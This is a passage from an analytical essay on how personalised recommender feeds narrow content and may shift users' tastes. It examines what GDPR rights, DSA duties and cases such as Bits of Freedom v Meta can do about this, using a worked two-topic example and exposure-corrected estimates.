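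But the user never denied making those clicks. They may mean that they like B as much as A but hardly ever see it, that they used to like B as much until the feed changed them, or that they enjoy A but don't want to be someone who watches it every evening. The platform's logs can help show whether the user still likes B. They are less useful for showing whether the feed changed the user, and they can't show what kind of person the user wants to be. The reviewer therefore has to ask the user what they mean, which is a good reason to let the user speak to a person.

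Sometimes the reviewer won't need to establish the facts. A platform risks little except some viewing time by believing a user who asks for more of B, whereas a lender that believes a borrower's promise to repay loses money if the borrower is wrong. The reviewer could therefore treat the complaint as an instruction and set the feed to half A and half B, regardless of the record. This would resolve many ordinary complaints, but it would be a poor response to a 14-year-old who asked for more dieting videos, and it would not help a user who wanted to prove how the feed had affected them.

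### Correcting for what the feed showed

A reviewer who does need the facts can start by correcting the clicks for exposure. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the system would show the post. Clicks on posts that the user had little chance of seeing then count for more. For the two topics, the estimated preference for A is

$$\hat{q}_A = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} c_i / p_i}{\sum_{i} c_i / p_i}$$

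Here $c_i$ is 1 if the user clicked on post $i$ and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the probability that the system would fill that place in the feed with a post on the same topic. The upper sum covers the posts about A, and the lower sum covers all posts shown.

In the fourth round, the probabilities were 0.962 for A and 0.038 for B. Dividing the clicks by these probabilities gives 481 / 0.962 = 500 for A and 19 / 0.038 = 500 for B. The estimate is 50%, which matches the user's equal interest in A and B. In this simple case, counting clicks per post shown would give the same answer. The weighting becomes useful when the probabilities vary from post to post, as they do in a real feed.

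Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems by comparing a recommendation to a treatment in a medical study. They tested it on film ratings they knew in full, but gave the estimator only about 5% of them. One set of predictions had an average error of 0.102 and a better set had 0.026. Ordinary averaging over the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the worse set first. The weighted estimates matched the true errors. A reviewer who judges a system by its uncorrected record could therefore certify the wrong system as accurate.

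Like counting clicks per post shown, this method becomes less reliable as the feed narrows and fails once a topic disappears. If the user had happened to click on 15 posts about B instead of 19, the estimate for A would have risen from 50% to 56%. Four fewer clicks on A would hardly have changed the estimate. By the next round, under the rule, only one or two posts in 1,000 would be about B, so a single click could decide the result.

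### Recovering the earlier taste

Now suppose the feed did change the user's taste for A, from 50% to 60%. If the system shows 1,000 more posts in the same proportions, the user clicks on about 577 posts about A and 15 about B. The weights turn these counts into 600 and 400, so the estimate is 60%.

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the user's present taste, not their earlier taste, because the weights correct for what the system showed and not for how the user changed. Schnabel and colleagues' method treats each person's true ratings as fixed. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, criticise ordinary weighting for ignoring how interests evolve and how earlier recommendations influence later behaviour. Their version lets the estimated chance that a user is shown an item vary over time. It is meant to better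 predict what the user will want next, so it does not recover what the user would have wanted without the feed.

The simplest way to find the user's earlier taste is to look at data from the first round. The user clicked on half of the posts about each topic in that round, so a weighted estimate from it alone gives 50%. But the GDPR discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need, so the platform may have deleted the log.

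Without early data, the reviewer could try to work backwards. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model users whose preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. They derive conditions under which a user's initial preferences can be calculated from their reactions, provided the model of change is known. In the two-topic example, each step backwards is

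$$t_{\text{before}} = \frac{t_{\text{after}} - r s}{1 - r}$$

where $t$ is the user's taste for A, $s$ is A's share of the round and $r$ is the rate at which taste follows the feed. With the true rate of a tenth, four steps back from 60% lead to 50%. A reviewer who assumed a rate of a twentieth would get 56%, and one who assumed a fifth would get 30%. The earlier taste is recoverable in principle, but a modest error about how people change can produce a completely wrong answer.

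A platform could also keep measuring taste by choosing a few posts at random. Suppose it chooses 50 of every 1,000 posts this way, split equally between A and B. After ten rounds, the user has seen 250 random posts on each topic, enough to measure their click rate on each to within about 6 percentage points. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) notes that some recommender research already uses a small unbiased dataset to correct for selection bias. To provide a history of the user's taste, the random posts should begin when the user joins, because posts added after the complaint measure only their current taste.

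None of this proves that the feed caused the change. A randomised comparison group would help estimate only the average effect. If average taste moved from 50% to 53% among users with an unpersonalised feed and from 50% to 60% among users with a personalised one, personalisation added 7 points on average, but this user might have reached 60% anyway.

| Evidence | If taste stayed at 50% | If taste moved to 60% |
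|---|---|---|
| Share of recent clicks | 96% | 97% |
| Recent clicks, weighted for exposure | 50% | 60% |
| First-round clicks, weighted for exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Random slots after the complaint | 50% | 60% |
| Comparison group | Average effect only | Average effect only |

### Users with nothing to contest

The user whose taste changed might read the reviewer's findings and reply that they are glad, because they enjoy A more than they used to and don't want the old balance back. The right to contest the decision doesn't help a user who has no complaint.

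There is a good case for leaving this user alone. All tastes have causes, and it would be strange for a platform to protect someone's autonomy by overruling what they now want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalising recommenders for shifting preferences, but they also warn against a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

But, as with consent, the user's approval may be a result of the feed. If present approval were decisive, a platform that changed people completely would be safer from challenge than one that changed them halfway and left them uneasy. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a system that had completely overwritten a user's preferences would still perform well by the usual measures as long as the user stayed engaged.

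A platform could test the user's approval by showing them how their feed developed, giving them a balanced feed for a few weeks, and then asking again. If the user still approves, that is better evidence than approval from someone who never knew how their feed developed. It isn't conclusive, because the user judges the balanced feed by their current taste.

Only the present user, whose preferences the system may already have shaped, can exercise the rights in Article 22(3), and a contented user won't do so. Any protection has to come from the prohibition in Article 22(1), which a regulator can enforce without a complaint if the user's consent was invalid and no other exception applies. If an exception does apply, the safeguards do not undo the change in the user's preferences.

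Other users might object if they knew about a decision, but the EDPS points out that people may not know they are subject to automated decisions. Mekić learned of X's restriction from other users, but nobody else can see that a viewer's feed has lost topic B. The GDPR requires a platform to give notice when it collects data, which is too early to describe what the feed will do, and users get the explanation under Article 15 only if they ask for it.

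Platforms would help more by regularly telling each user how their feed had changed and how often they clicked on the posts they saw about each topic. Without such reports, the number of complaints is a poor measure of how well a platform treats its users. If a feed shifted the tastes of a million users, one in a hundred noticed and one in ten of those complained, the platform would receive 1,000 complaints, and it might receive fewer if the feed changed people more thoroughly.

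### What a successful challenge could change

The simplest remedy is a reset, in which the platform deletes the profile and starts again. A user who still likes A and B equally would benefit if the new first round were balanced, although a chance imbalance could start the narrowing again. A reset would help less if the user's taste had moved to 60% in favor of A. Even after a balanced first round, 60% of their clicks would go to A. If their taste stayed there, A would fill 69% of the second round, 92% of the third and more than 99% of the fourth. The reset would also have to deal with accounts that the user followed because of the old ranking, or those accounts would influence the new feed from the start.

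The platform could instead exclude particular data, for example by ignoring clicks from the later rounds, when the user had little choice, and keeping those from the first. In a system like X's, which predicts from the user's recent history, removing items from it could change the ranking without retraining. The network would still contain what it learned from other users' logs, but few complaints of this kind depend on that.

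Changing how the ranker uses the data would last longer. If the system in the example used weighted clicks, the user with the fixed taste would keep a feed that was half A. The user whose taste had moved to 60% A would get 69% A, because the rule still favours the leading topic. The platform would have to replace that rule too to make the feed match the user's present taste.

A more ambitious change is to design the system with its effects on preferences in mind. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender for long-term engagement, then added rewards for recommending items that users would also have valued under their initial preferences or the preferences they would have had after random recommendations. This cut the engagement score by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the recommendations' score under users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. In Dean and Morgenstern's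 model, a suitable random mix of items could keep a user's preferences close to where they began, while repeatedly recommending the single item closest to those preferences could not.

Those results come from simulated users and a mathematical model, and a platform would lose engagement if it adopted the penalty. An individual also can't use Article 22(3) to demand a new objective for everyone. A reviewer could normally offer, at most, a different setting for one user, such as a cap on any topic's share of the feed.

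Compensation is another possible remedy, and the GDPR allows it for non-material damage. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), a law firm's review of recent judgments, reports that in Quirin Privatbank the Court of Justice accepted that such damage can include fear or annoyance caused by a breach. The court also held that the controller's degree of fault does not affect the amount. In another case, the EU's General Court awarded someone €400 because the European Commission had transferred their data to the United States without a valid legal mechanism. An appeal was pending when the review appeared.

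A user could therefore ask for compensation without proving a financial loss, but they would still have to show that a breach of the GDPR caused their annoyance. Someone who learned that a platform had unlawfully narrowed their feed might be able to show this. A claim that the feed changed their taste would be harder to prove because such a change is hard to trace, and a user who is happy with the change would have no annoyance to claim for.

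### Billions of rankings

The most obvious practical objection to human review is that platforms produce too many rankings for people to check. Checking every page for a million users could take more than 20,000 reviewers.

Article 22(3) gives users a right to obtain human intervention, but it does not require a person to approve every ranking in advance. If the contested decision is the profile and the ranker's continuing use of it, the reviewer could examine a three-month summary of what the system showed, how often the user clicked on each topic and how the proportions changed, instead of reviewing each page separately.

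The workload would be manageable. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and one in a thousand asks for a review each year. At half an hour per review, the 100,000 reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 people working 1,600 hours a year. If one user in a hundred asked, the platform would need about 310 people, which would be a significant but feasible cost for a company of that size. Software could prepare the summaries and apply the exposure correction, provided the reviewer could still disagree with the result.

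If a court instead treated each page as a separate decision, the user could contest only individual pages, and reviewing them one at a time would achieve very little.

Platforms could also look for problems that nobody reports. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a sample of decisions and gives 10% as an example. A platform that produces ten million ranked pages a day would then have to review a million of them daily, which would take more than 2,000 reviewers at one minute per page. Reviewing a fixed number of user histories would be more practical, and it could show a feed narrowing over time, which a single page can't. With 1,000 randomly chosen histories, a platform could estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, the share of users whose feeds had narrowed. The audit would not replace reviews that individuals request.

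If reviewers often have to correct the feed, the platform should reconsider the ranker instead of hiring more reviewers. The EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of poor design, and thinks such a system should not go into use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Suppose the feeds of 300 of the 1,000 sampled users had narrowed by chance. Correcting those 300 profiles would not help users outside the sample, and if the platform kept the same ranking rule, the corrected feeds could soon narrow again.

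## What the other GDPR rights add

Most GDPR rights don't depend on Article 22. A user can ask a platform to hand over their data, to correct or delete it, and sometimes to stop profiling them, even if no recommendation has seriously affected them. But these rights deal with what a platform stores and does, and correcting a database doesn't reverse a change in the user's tastes.

### Can an inferred interest be wrong?

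Under Article 5(1)(d), a controller must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 16 lets people require the controller to correct inaccurate data about them. To correct an entry such as "interested in A", a user first has to show that the entry is their personal data even though the platform produced it.

The Court of Justice largely settled this point in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, asked for his marked exam script. The Irish accountants' institute refused, saying the script contained no personal data. The Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, as long as the information relates to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were therefore both his personal data. The case arose under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR's definition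 is much the same. A predicted interest describes the user and helps determine what they see, so it should count as personal data too.

Showing that the entry is wrong is harder. The Court said a candidate can't use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The exam was supposed to measure what Nowak knew at the time, and his errors were part of that measurement. The Court's examples of real inaccuracy were swapped scripts, lost cover sheets, and comments that didn't record what the examiner thought.

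A platform can also attribute one person's clicks to another, as with a swapped script, if a child borrows a parent's phone and watches 40 cartoons. But an interest that the system correctly calculates from the user's own clicks is more like a comment that accurately records an examiner's harsh opinion. The Court didn't say whether a candidate could have such an opinion corrected for being unjustified.

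### A profile that fits because of the feed

In the earlier example, a user who liked topics A and B equally ended up with a feed that was 96% A. In one version their preference for A stayed at 50%, and in the other it rose to 60%. Whether their profile is accurate depends on what it is meant to describe.

| Claim about the user | Taste stayed at 50% | Taste moved to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked mostly on A in the latest round | Accurate | Accurate |
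| Will click mostly on A in the present feed | Accurate | Accurate |
| Prefers A to B | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Preferred A to B before joining | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

A real profile may contain only a number, such as 0.96 for topic A. Under *Nowak*, its accuracy depends on its purpose. The platform will say that the purpose is to predict clicks, which makes the number accurate in both versions. But the GDPR requires controllers to specify their purposes explicitly, so the user can point to the platform's own description of what it does. A platform that promises to show people what they love has promised to measure liking, and 0.96 is wrong as a measure of liking in both versions.

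A later judgment, *Deldits* (C-247/23, March 2025), gives this argument some support. Hungary's asylum authority had registered a trans man as female and refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. The Court again judged the data's accuracy by the purpose of collecting it. If the register existed to identify the man, the relevant fact was the gender he lived in. The authority could ask for reasonable evidence of that, but not for proof of surgery. A platform could similarly ask a user for some evidence of their taste, though it already holds most of that evidence.

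Neither judgment helps a user whose taste has changed and who wants the profile to show their old taste. Helbing, in *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*, concludes that data tied to a particular time don't become inaccurate when the person later changes. A log from the first month that implies a taste of 50% is therefore still accurate, and so is a current profile of 60%. Accuracy under the GDPR depends on whether the data match the person as they are or were, not as they would have been without the system. The user's objection is to the system's influence on their taste, which doesn't make the data inaccurate.

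Article 16 does offer this user a smaller remedy, because it also lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement. The user could add that their interest in A grew while A filled between 60% and 96% of their feed. The ranker might ignore this, but a human reviewer would be less likely to treat the ranker's number as evidence of an interest that formed independently of the feed.

Under Article 18, a user who contests the accuracy of data can also, with some exceptions, stop the platform from using them while it checks whether they are accurate. The platform would meanwhile have to choose what to show the user without relying on the contested interest. If the feed became more balanced as a result, the user's new clicks would be better evidence of their taste than the disputed ones.

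### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argued that data protection law was failing to protect people from what companies infer about them. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk inferences", meaning those that damage privacy or reputation and those that are hard to verify but used in important decisions. A company would have to justify in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

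In a summary of the proposal, the Oxford Internet Institute calls for standards on when companies may infer political opinions or mental health from clicks, and for minimum levels of testing before and after deployment. A feed could easily pass an ordinary reliability test. The predictor in the two-topic example is right about 96% of the time, largely because the feed is nearly all A. A better test would use equal numbers of randomly chosen posts about A and B. If the user's taste had stayed at 50%, only half their clicks in this test would go to A, and the same predictor would be right half the time.

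The requirement to justify the data would help this user more, because the platform would have to explain why it infers a preference from a round in which 38 of 1,000 posts were about B.

Part of the proposal may be unnecessary. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argued in *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions. If they are right, a user can challenge an interest score under Article 16 on the ground that the method behind it ignores exposure. The proposed right is also limited, because it covers inferences that are merely hard to verify only when they are used for an important decision. Users of an entertainment feed would face much the same problem as they do with Article 22's requirement of "similarly significant" effects.

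### Objecting to the profiling

Article 21 lets a user object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the platform must then stop both the marketing and any profiling related to it. To object to other profiling, the user needs grounds relating to their particular situation. The platform must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

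The second version also depends on the platform's legal basis, and in practice it applies to a commercial feed only if that basis is "legitimate interests". If the platform relies on consent, the user can withdraw consent instead. If it relies on a contract, the user can't object without first showing that the contract doesn't require personalisation.

Adverts in a feed are probably direct marketing. In 2021, the Court of Justice took that view of adverts placed among the messages in an email inbox (*StWL*, C-102/20), though it was interpreting the EU's separate rules on electronic privacy. A shop's personalised product suggestions are also likely to count. A video that nobody paid to promote is much less likely to, even if the platform shows it to keep the user around for the next advert. A user may therefore be able to stop a platform from using their viewing history for adverts, but not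 from using it to rank videos.

What counts as compelling depends on what the company would lose. In a case before Sweden's data protection authority (Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten, 2021), a Spotify customer who had paid through PayPal asked the company to delete their card details. According to the decision, Spotify held no card details, only an identifier for the payment method that customers use when they register for a free trial. Spotify treated the request as an objection and replied that its interest in keeping the identifier was stronger. The authority reprimanded Spotify for answering unclearly. The company's reason for keeping such an identifier is obvious, since without it the same person could take one free trial after another. A platform would find it harder to show a compelling need to profile someone who objects, because it can show them posts by date instead.

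Profiling can be unlawful even if no one has objected to it. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that in March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court found that Amazon's interest-based advertising failed the test for legitimate interests. According to PPC Land, the judges did not rule on whether Amazon had respected the right to object under Article 21, because they considered it outside the scope of the regulator's investigation. They also annulled the €746 million fine. Foo (2026) reports in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* that they sent the case back and criticised the regulator for imposing the fine almost automatically, without considering other sanctions. The regulator, the CNPD (2026), maintains that its action made Amazon comply.

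Like withdrawing consent, a successful objection doesn't reverse an earlier change in taste.

### What erasure removes

Article 17 gives users a right to erasure only on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection, unlawful processing, or data that the platform no longer needs. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems Under GDPR* (Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram, 2019) overstates this right by describing it as unconditional. Another ground covers data that online services collected from children on the basis of consent, which could help the 14-year-old who was shown dieting videos. Deletion can take up to 180 days, according to a Google Cloud estimate cited in the paper, because copies remain in caches, backups and other data centres.

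A platform can delete a user's history and any scores it has calculated for that user, but its system may still hold what it learned from that user about everyone else. Suppose the system has found that 20% of the people who watched one cycling video (10,000 of 50,000) also watched a second. Removing one person who watched both changes the figure to 19.998%. That percentage is no longer information about the person, and the GDPR doesn't require the platform to delete it.

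Neural networks are harder to judge, because they can memorise details about individuals. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. It also accepted that regulators could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model. To be sure of removing one person's contribution, a platform can retrain from scratch without their data. Routine retraining on newer logs doesn't guarantee removal if each version starts from the previous one's parameters.

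For a user who believes that a feed changed them, even perfect erasure may destroy the only evidence that A grew from 60% to 96% of what they saw. They would do better to ask for a copy of their history first. If the platform wants to delete data it no longer needs, Article 18 lets the user require it to keep the data for a legal claim.

### The complaints against eight streaming services

Under Article 15, users can demand a copy of their data from a company and information about how it uses that data. In January 2019, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Amazon Prime, Apple Music, DAZN, Flimmit, Netflix, SoundCloud, Spotify and YouTube over how they handled such requests. According to noyb's *Netflix, Spotify & YouTube*, DAZN and SoundCloud had not answered at all, and none of the automated systems the group tested had supplied all the relevant data.

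At least two of the complaints led to fines. The Dutch authority fined Netflix €4.75 million in November 2024 for being unclear about why it used people's data, whom it shared it with and how long it kept it, according to the EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Netflix for not properly informing customers*. Netflix objected to the decision, according to PYMNTS's *Dutch Authority Fines Netflix $4.95 Million for Alleged GDPR Violations*. Sweden's authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5.4 million) in June 2023. PPC Land reports that an appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine two years later. The judges considered the breaches minor but took account of Spotify's turnover and number of users.

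Other complaints produced data but no fine. In August 2025, after a wait of more than six years, Austria's authority ordered Google to give the YouTube complainant full access within four weeks, subject to appeal (noyb, 2025). Google had referred the complainant to its download tools, but PPC Land reports that the files were in technical formats an average user could not understand. DAZN supplied the complainant's data piece by piece until an Austrian court ordered it to hand over the last item in September 2023 (noyb, *Streaming service DAZN took almost five years to answer a simple access*, 2023). In September 2020, the Austrian authority rejected the complaint against Flimmit without examining whether the company had broken the law. Austrian law allowed this once Flimmit had supplied what was missing (noyb, 2020).

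The Amazon complaint was still pending in 2025, when noyb last asked for an update. SoundCloud's was awaiting a decision in January 2023, according to noyb's case list, and Apple's was one of the seven still undecided in mid-2021. By that time an authority had lost one of the files, and noyb warned in *2,5 years and still no decision on streaming complaints* (2021) that companies had probably deleted some of the data. Such a delay could make it impossible for someone to reconstruct their earlier tastes.

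The Spotify case best shows what a user might receive from an access request. In the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023), Spotify reported 753,575 access requests in about 13 months. It divided its answers into the data it thought most relevant, technical logs, and anything else a user specifically requested, such as a longer listening history. The authority accepted this arrangement but objected that some of the accompanying information was too unclear for users to check what happened to their data, and that Spotify described the technical logs only in English by default.

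But the authority did not check what data Spotify held or whether it handed over all of it. A listening history records what someone played, but correcting it for exposure also requires a record of what the app offered. A user would be wise to ask specifically for that record. The Mekić rulings suggest that a court will examine secrecy claims closely.

Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) reports that in March the Court of Justice held that an access request can be abusive, which may make access harder in some cases. The ruling shouldn't stop users who want to know how a feed treated them, because that is an ordinary use of the right. The same month, 25 data protection authorities began a joint review of how organisations inform people about the use of their data, which may make access easier in other cases.

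### Duties that need no request

Rights that users must invoke don't protect those who are content with how a feed has changed them, but the GDPR's general duties still cover these users. Article 5(1)(a) requires all processing to be fair. According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, this excludes processing that is unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. The requirement applies whether or not there is a decision or a significant effect.

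Fairness is probably the GDPR rule that comes closest to addressing a preference that the system helped to create. Suppose a job board knows that a few early clicks can fill a nurse's page with lower-paid jobs, but tells the nurse only that it finds "the best matches". The nurse could argue that this is both harmful and misleading, whether or not they have come to prefer those jobs. Article 5(2) also helps because it puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the controller, here the job board, which has the logs and can run experiments.

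The fairness principle is weak because it is vague. Regulators have used it against manipulative design. In 2023, Ireland's authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because its pop-ups nudged children towards public settings. A pop-up is easy to inspect, but to call a gradual change in taste unfair, a regulator would have to decide which influences are acceptable. It is not obvious, for example, that a music app wrongs anyone by leading a rock fan to jazz.

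Article 25 requires platforms to build the data protection principles into their systems. This could help reconcile keeping logs to check whether users' tastes have changed with keeping as little data as possible. A platform could delete the detailed log and keep two monthly totals for each topic, one for posts shown and one for clicks. For 50 topics, that is 1,200 numbers a year per user, enough to show a feed narrowing without recording which posts the user saw.

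Article 35 also requires a platform to assess the impact of processing in advance if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Its examples include extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and, unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the processing to be solely automated. Another example is the large-scale use of sensitive data, which is relevant to feeds that reveal political opinions. A feed can need an assessment even if it fits neither example.

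A serious assessment of a feed would include an experiment comparing new users' later tastes with and without personalisation. To reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, the experiment would need about 10,000 users in each group, a tiny share of a large platform's users. But Article 35 doesn't prescribe this experiment, and the platform doesn't have to publish its assessment. The platform has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain after its own precautions.

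### Interest lists that users can edit

Some platforms now let users see and change the interests inferred about them. In December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which lists topics based on a user's activity in its Reels video feed and lets them ask for more or less of each. TikTok has sliders for broad topics such as sport and travel. These tools are far quicker than a formal request, and users don't have to prove anything.

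Whether an edit counts as rectification depends on what the ranker does with it. If the list is only a readable summary and the ranker keeps using the old scores, the edit corrects the summary but not the scores. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's older controls using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. They estimated that "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" about 43%.

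The two-topic example shows why a sincere edit may achieve little. Suppose the user's taste is still 50%, and they set both topics to equal. The system gives the list a weight of $\lambda$ and the squared rule from the earlier example a weight of $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is less than a half, A's share of the feed settles at

$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda}$$

If the user's stated preferences get a weight of one fifth, A's share falls from 96% to about 89% and stays there. Although the user has stated those preferences exactly, the system keeps collecting clicks from a lopsided feed, and the clicks outweigh them. The feed returns to equal shares only if the weight is at least a half.

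A heavier weight creates a different problem, because the list may be wrong too. The platform chooses which topics to suggest, and a user who has hardly seen B for months may not think to add it. The experiments with targeted adverts suggest that people can also accept a label because a system has given it to them. If the app proposes "cycling" after a month of cycling videos and the user agrees, the feed has influenced the self-description that the app will now use to choose what to show.

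A platform could reduce this risk by offering topics the user hasn't seen lately. It could also store the user's edits separately from inferred interests and record the date of each edit. The user who ticked A and B equally when they joined would then have evidence of how they once described themselves, which most of the logs don't contain.

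## How EU platform and AI rules treat the same systems

The GDPR applies to recommender systems only because they process personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates them directly, without requiring anyone to identify a decision about one person. Its definition of a recommender system includes partially as well as fully automated systems, so a platform is still covered if its engineers set the weights. The EDPB noted in its draft guidelines on the two laws that even a list of bestsellers that is the same for every visitor is a recommendation.

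But the DSA doesn't cover every service. It defines an "online platform" as a service that stores content at its users' request and makes it public. TikTok, X and job boards that carry employers' adverts all do this. A streaming service that licenses its own catalogue probably doesn't, so the listener whose app led them from rock to jazz may have only the GDPR to rely on. The strictest DSA duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, a status that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

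### The duties in the DSA

Under Article 27, all but the smallest platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This information is the same for everyone, so the user whose feed became 96% topic A would learn that clicks matter, but not that the system had hardly shown them anything else. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) also requires a control, in the part of the interface where the ranking appears, that lets users switch between them at any time.

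Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban fits a misleading button or a hidden menu much better than a ranking that gradually changes someone's taste. It also excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, such as a pop-up that pressures people into sharing more data.

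Articles 34 and 35 go further than the others by requiring very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The listed risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's mental well-being.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not list preference shifts as a systemic risk, so a regulator would have to connect a shift to one of the risks it does list. That would be hard for a change in someone's taste in jazz but easier for a change in political views, because Article 34 covers effects on elections. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only the effect on each voter.

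### Whether profiling must stop when the user turns it off

Article 38 has no rule on what a platform may record while someone uses the unprofiled feed. In paragraph 87 of its 2025 draft, the EDPB said that the platform cannot lawfully keep profiling that person for future recommendations, for example in case they switch back. This applies even to someone who switches several times a day. The EDPB also wanted platforms to present both options equally on first use, and to profile only users who had chosen the profiled one.

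Meta replied that these requirements are "not found in either the DSA or the GDPR" and would make it harder to design an intuitive service. Meta is right about the wording of the DSA. But the EDPB relied on the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and data protection by design, and a platform hardly needs to profile someone for a feed they have turned off. The demand that platforms wait for users to choose profiling is harder to derive from those principles, because it comes close to requiring consent even where the GDPR might accept another legal basis.

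Meta also said the draft prohibited collecting any data for profiling while the option is active. The draft's summary could be read that way, but paragraph 87 covered only profiling for recommendations. The EDPB kept the rule in the final version of September 2026 and clarified that it concerns profiling for recommendations. The final summary adds that platforms should honour users' choices.

Under paragraph 88 of the draft, platforms were not to keep a history of users' earlier choices about their recommender. If those choices included edits to a list of interests, the rule would have removed some of the best evidence of how people described themselves before the feed influenced them. The final version lets platforms process these choices for other purposes if they have a separate legal basis, so they could keep the history with the user's consent.

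The final guidelines also connect the DSA's treatment of content moderation with the exception in Article 22(2)(b) for decisions authorised by law. The EDPB's report on the consultation mentions no similar change for recommendations, so it gives little support to platforms arguing that the DSA authorises a personalised feed.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025. The group complained that people could hardly find these feeds, and that the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them or moved to another section.

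On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice and to make the option without profiling directly accessible where it had been hard to find. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, explains that the court also found a "dark pattern" under Article 25 of the DSA, because having to choose repeatedly wears people down. Meta could have argued that Article 25 doesn't apply because the GDPR already covers this practice, since each reset leads to more profiling. The order doesn't depend on that point, because the court also found breaches of Articles 27(3) and 38.

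The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*. An interim ruling gave the company until 31 December, and it made the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the order. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed technical problems.

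By the time of the appeal, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA, though it intends to contest it in full proceedings. It argued mainly that the case was no longer urgent after the Dutch elections of October 2025. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed on 10 March, because the claims were meant to stop a continuing breach and protect users' freedom to gather information.

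It also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, but Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days and owe nothing more under this order. Its revenue is more than €10 million an hour, so the penalty alone gives it little reason to comply.

Bits of Freedom lost on two smaller points. The judges thought Instagram users would recognise a small downward arrow as a menu. They didn't decide whether Meta may remove useful functions from the unprofiled version, because the group had not made a claim about that. A platform could therefore still discourage people from using the unprofiled version by making it worse.

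The ruling covers only the Netherlands, and it could be overturned. Bits of Freedom said in May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Meta also argues that the Commission and other European regulators should handle the matter, rather than national courts. The DSA gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise compliance with Article 38, but this rule divides work between public authorities and doesn't obviously prevent a court from hearing a civil claim.

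### A chronological feed of accounts the ranker suggested

Meta now offers Dutch users an alternative feed that shows posts in chronological order from the accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). This satisfies users who want Meta to stop choosing posts for them, but it does less for those who followed many of those accounts because Meta recommended them. Some participants in the X experiment had likewise followed accounts because X recommended them.

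Suppose someone follows 20 accounts about topic A and 20 about topic B, all of which post equally often. Over a year, the ranked feed leads them to follow 30 more about A and two more about B. When they switch to the chronological feed, 50 of their 72 accounts are about A, so A makes up 69% of what they see. That share is much lower than the 96% in the ranked feed, and it doesn't grow, because a chronological feed doesn't depend on clicks. But to get back to an even split, they would have to unfollow 28 of the accounts about A.

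The feed may also keep influencing them after they switch. If their taste for A had reached 60% and still moved a tenth of the way towards A's share of the feed in each round, ten more rounds at 69% would raise it to about 66%. A ranked feed that was almost entirely A would have raised it to about 86%, so switching slows the change but doesn't reverse it.

When a user later switches back to the ranked feed, paragraph 87 leaves the platform with only their old profile, in which A has 96%. Under the squared rule from the earlier example, their first ranked page would be more than 99% A. It would be about 84% A if the platform had learned from their clicks on the chronological feed. The platform could avoid this without secret profiling by offering to delete the old profile or asking permission to learn from the chronological feed.

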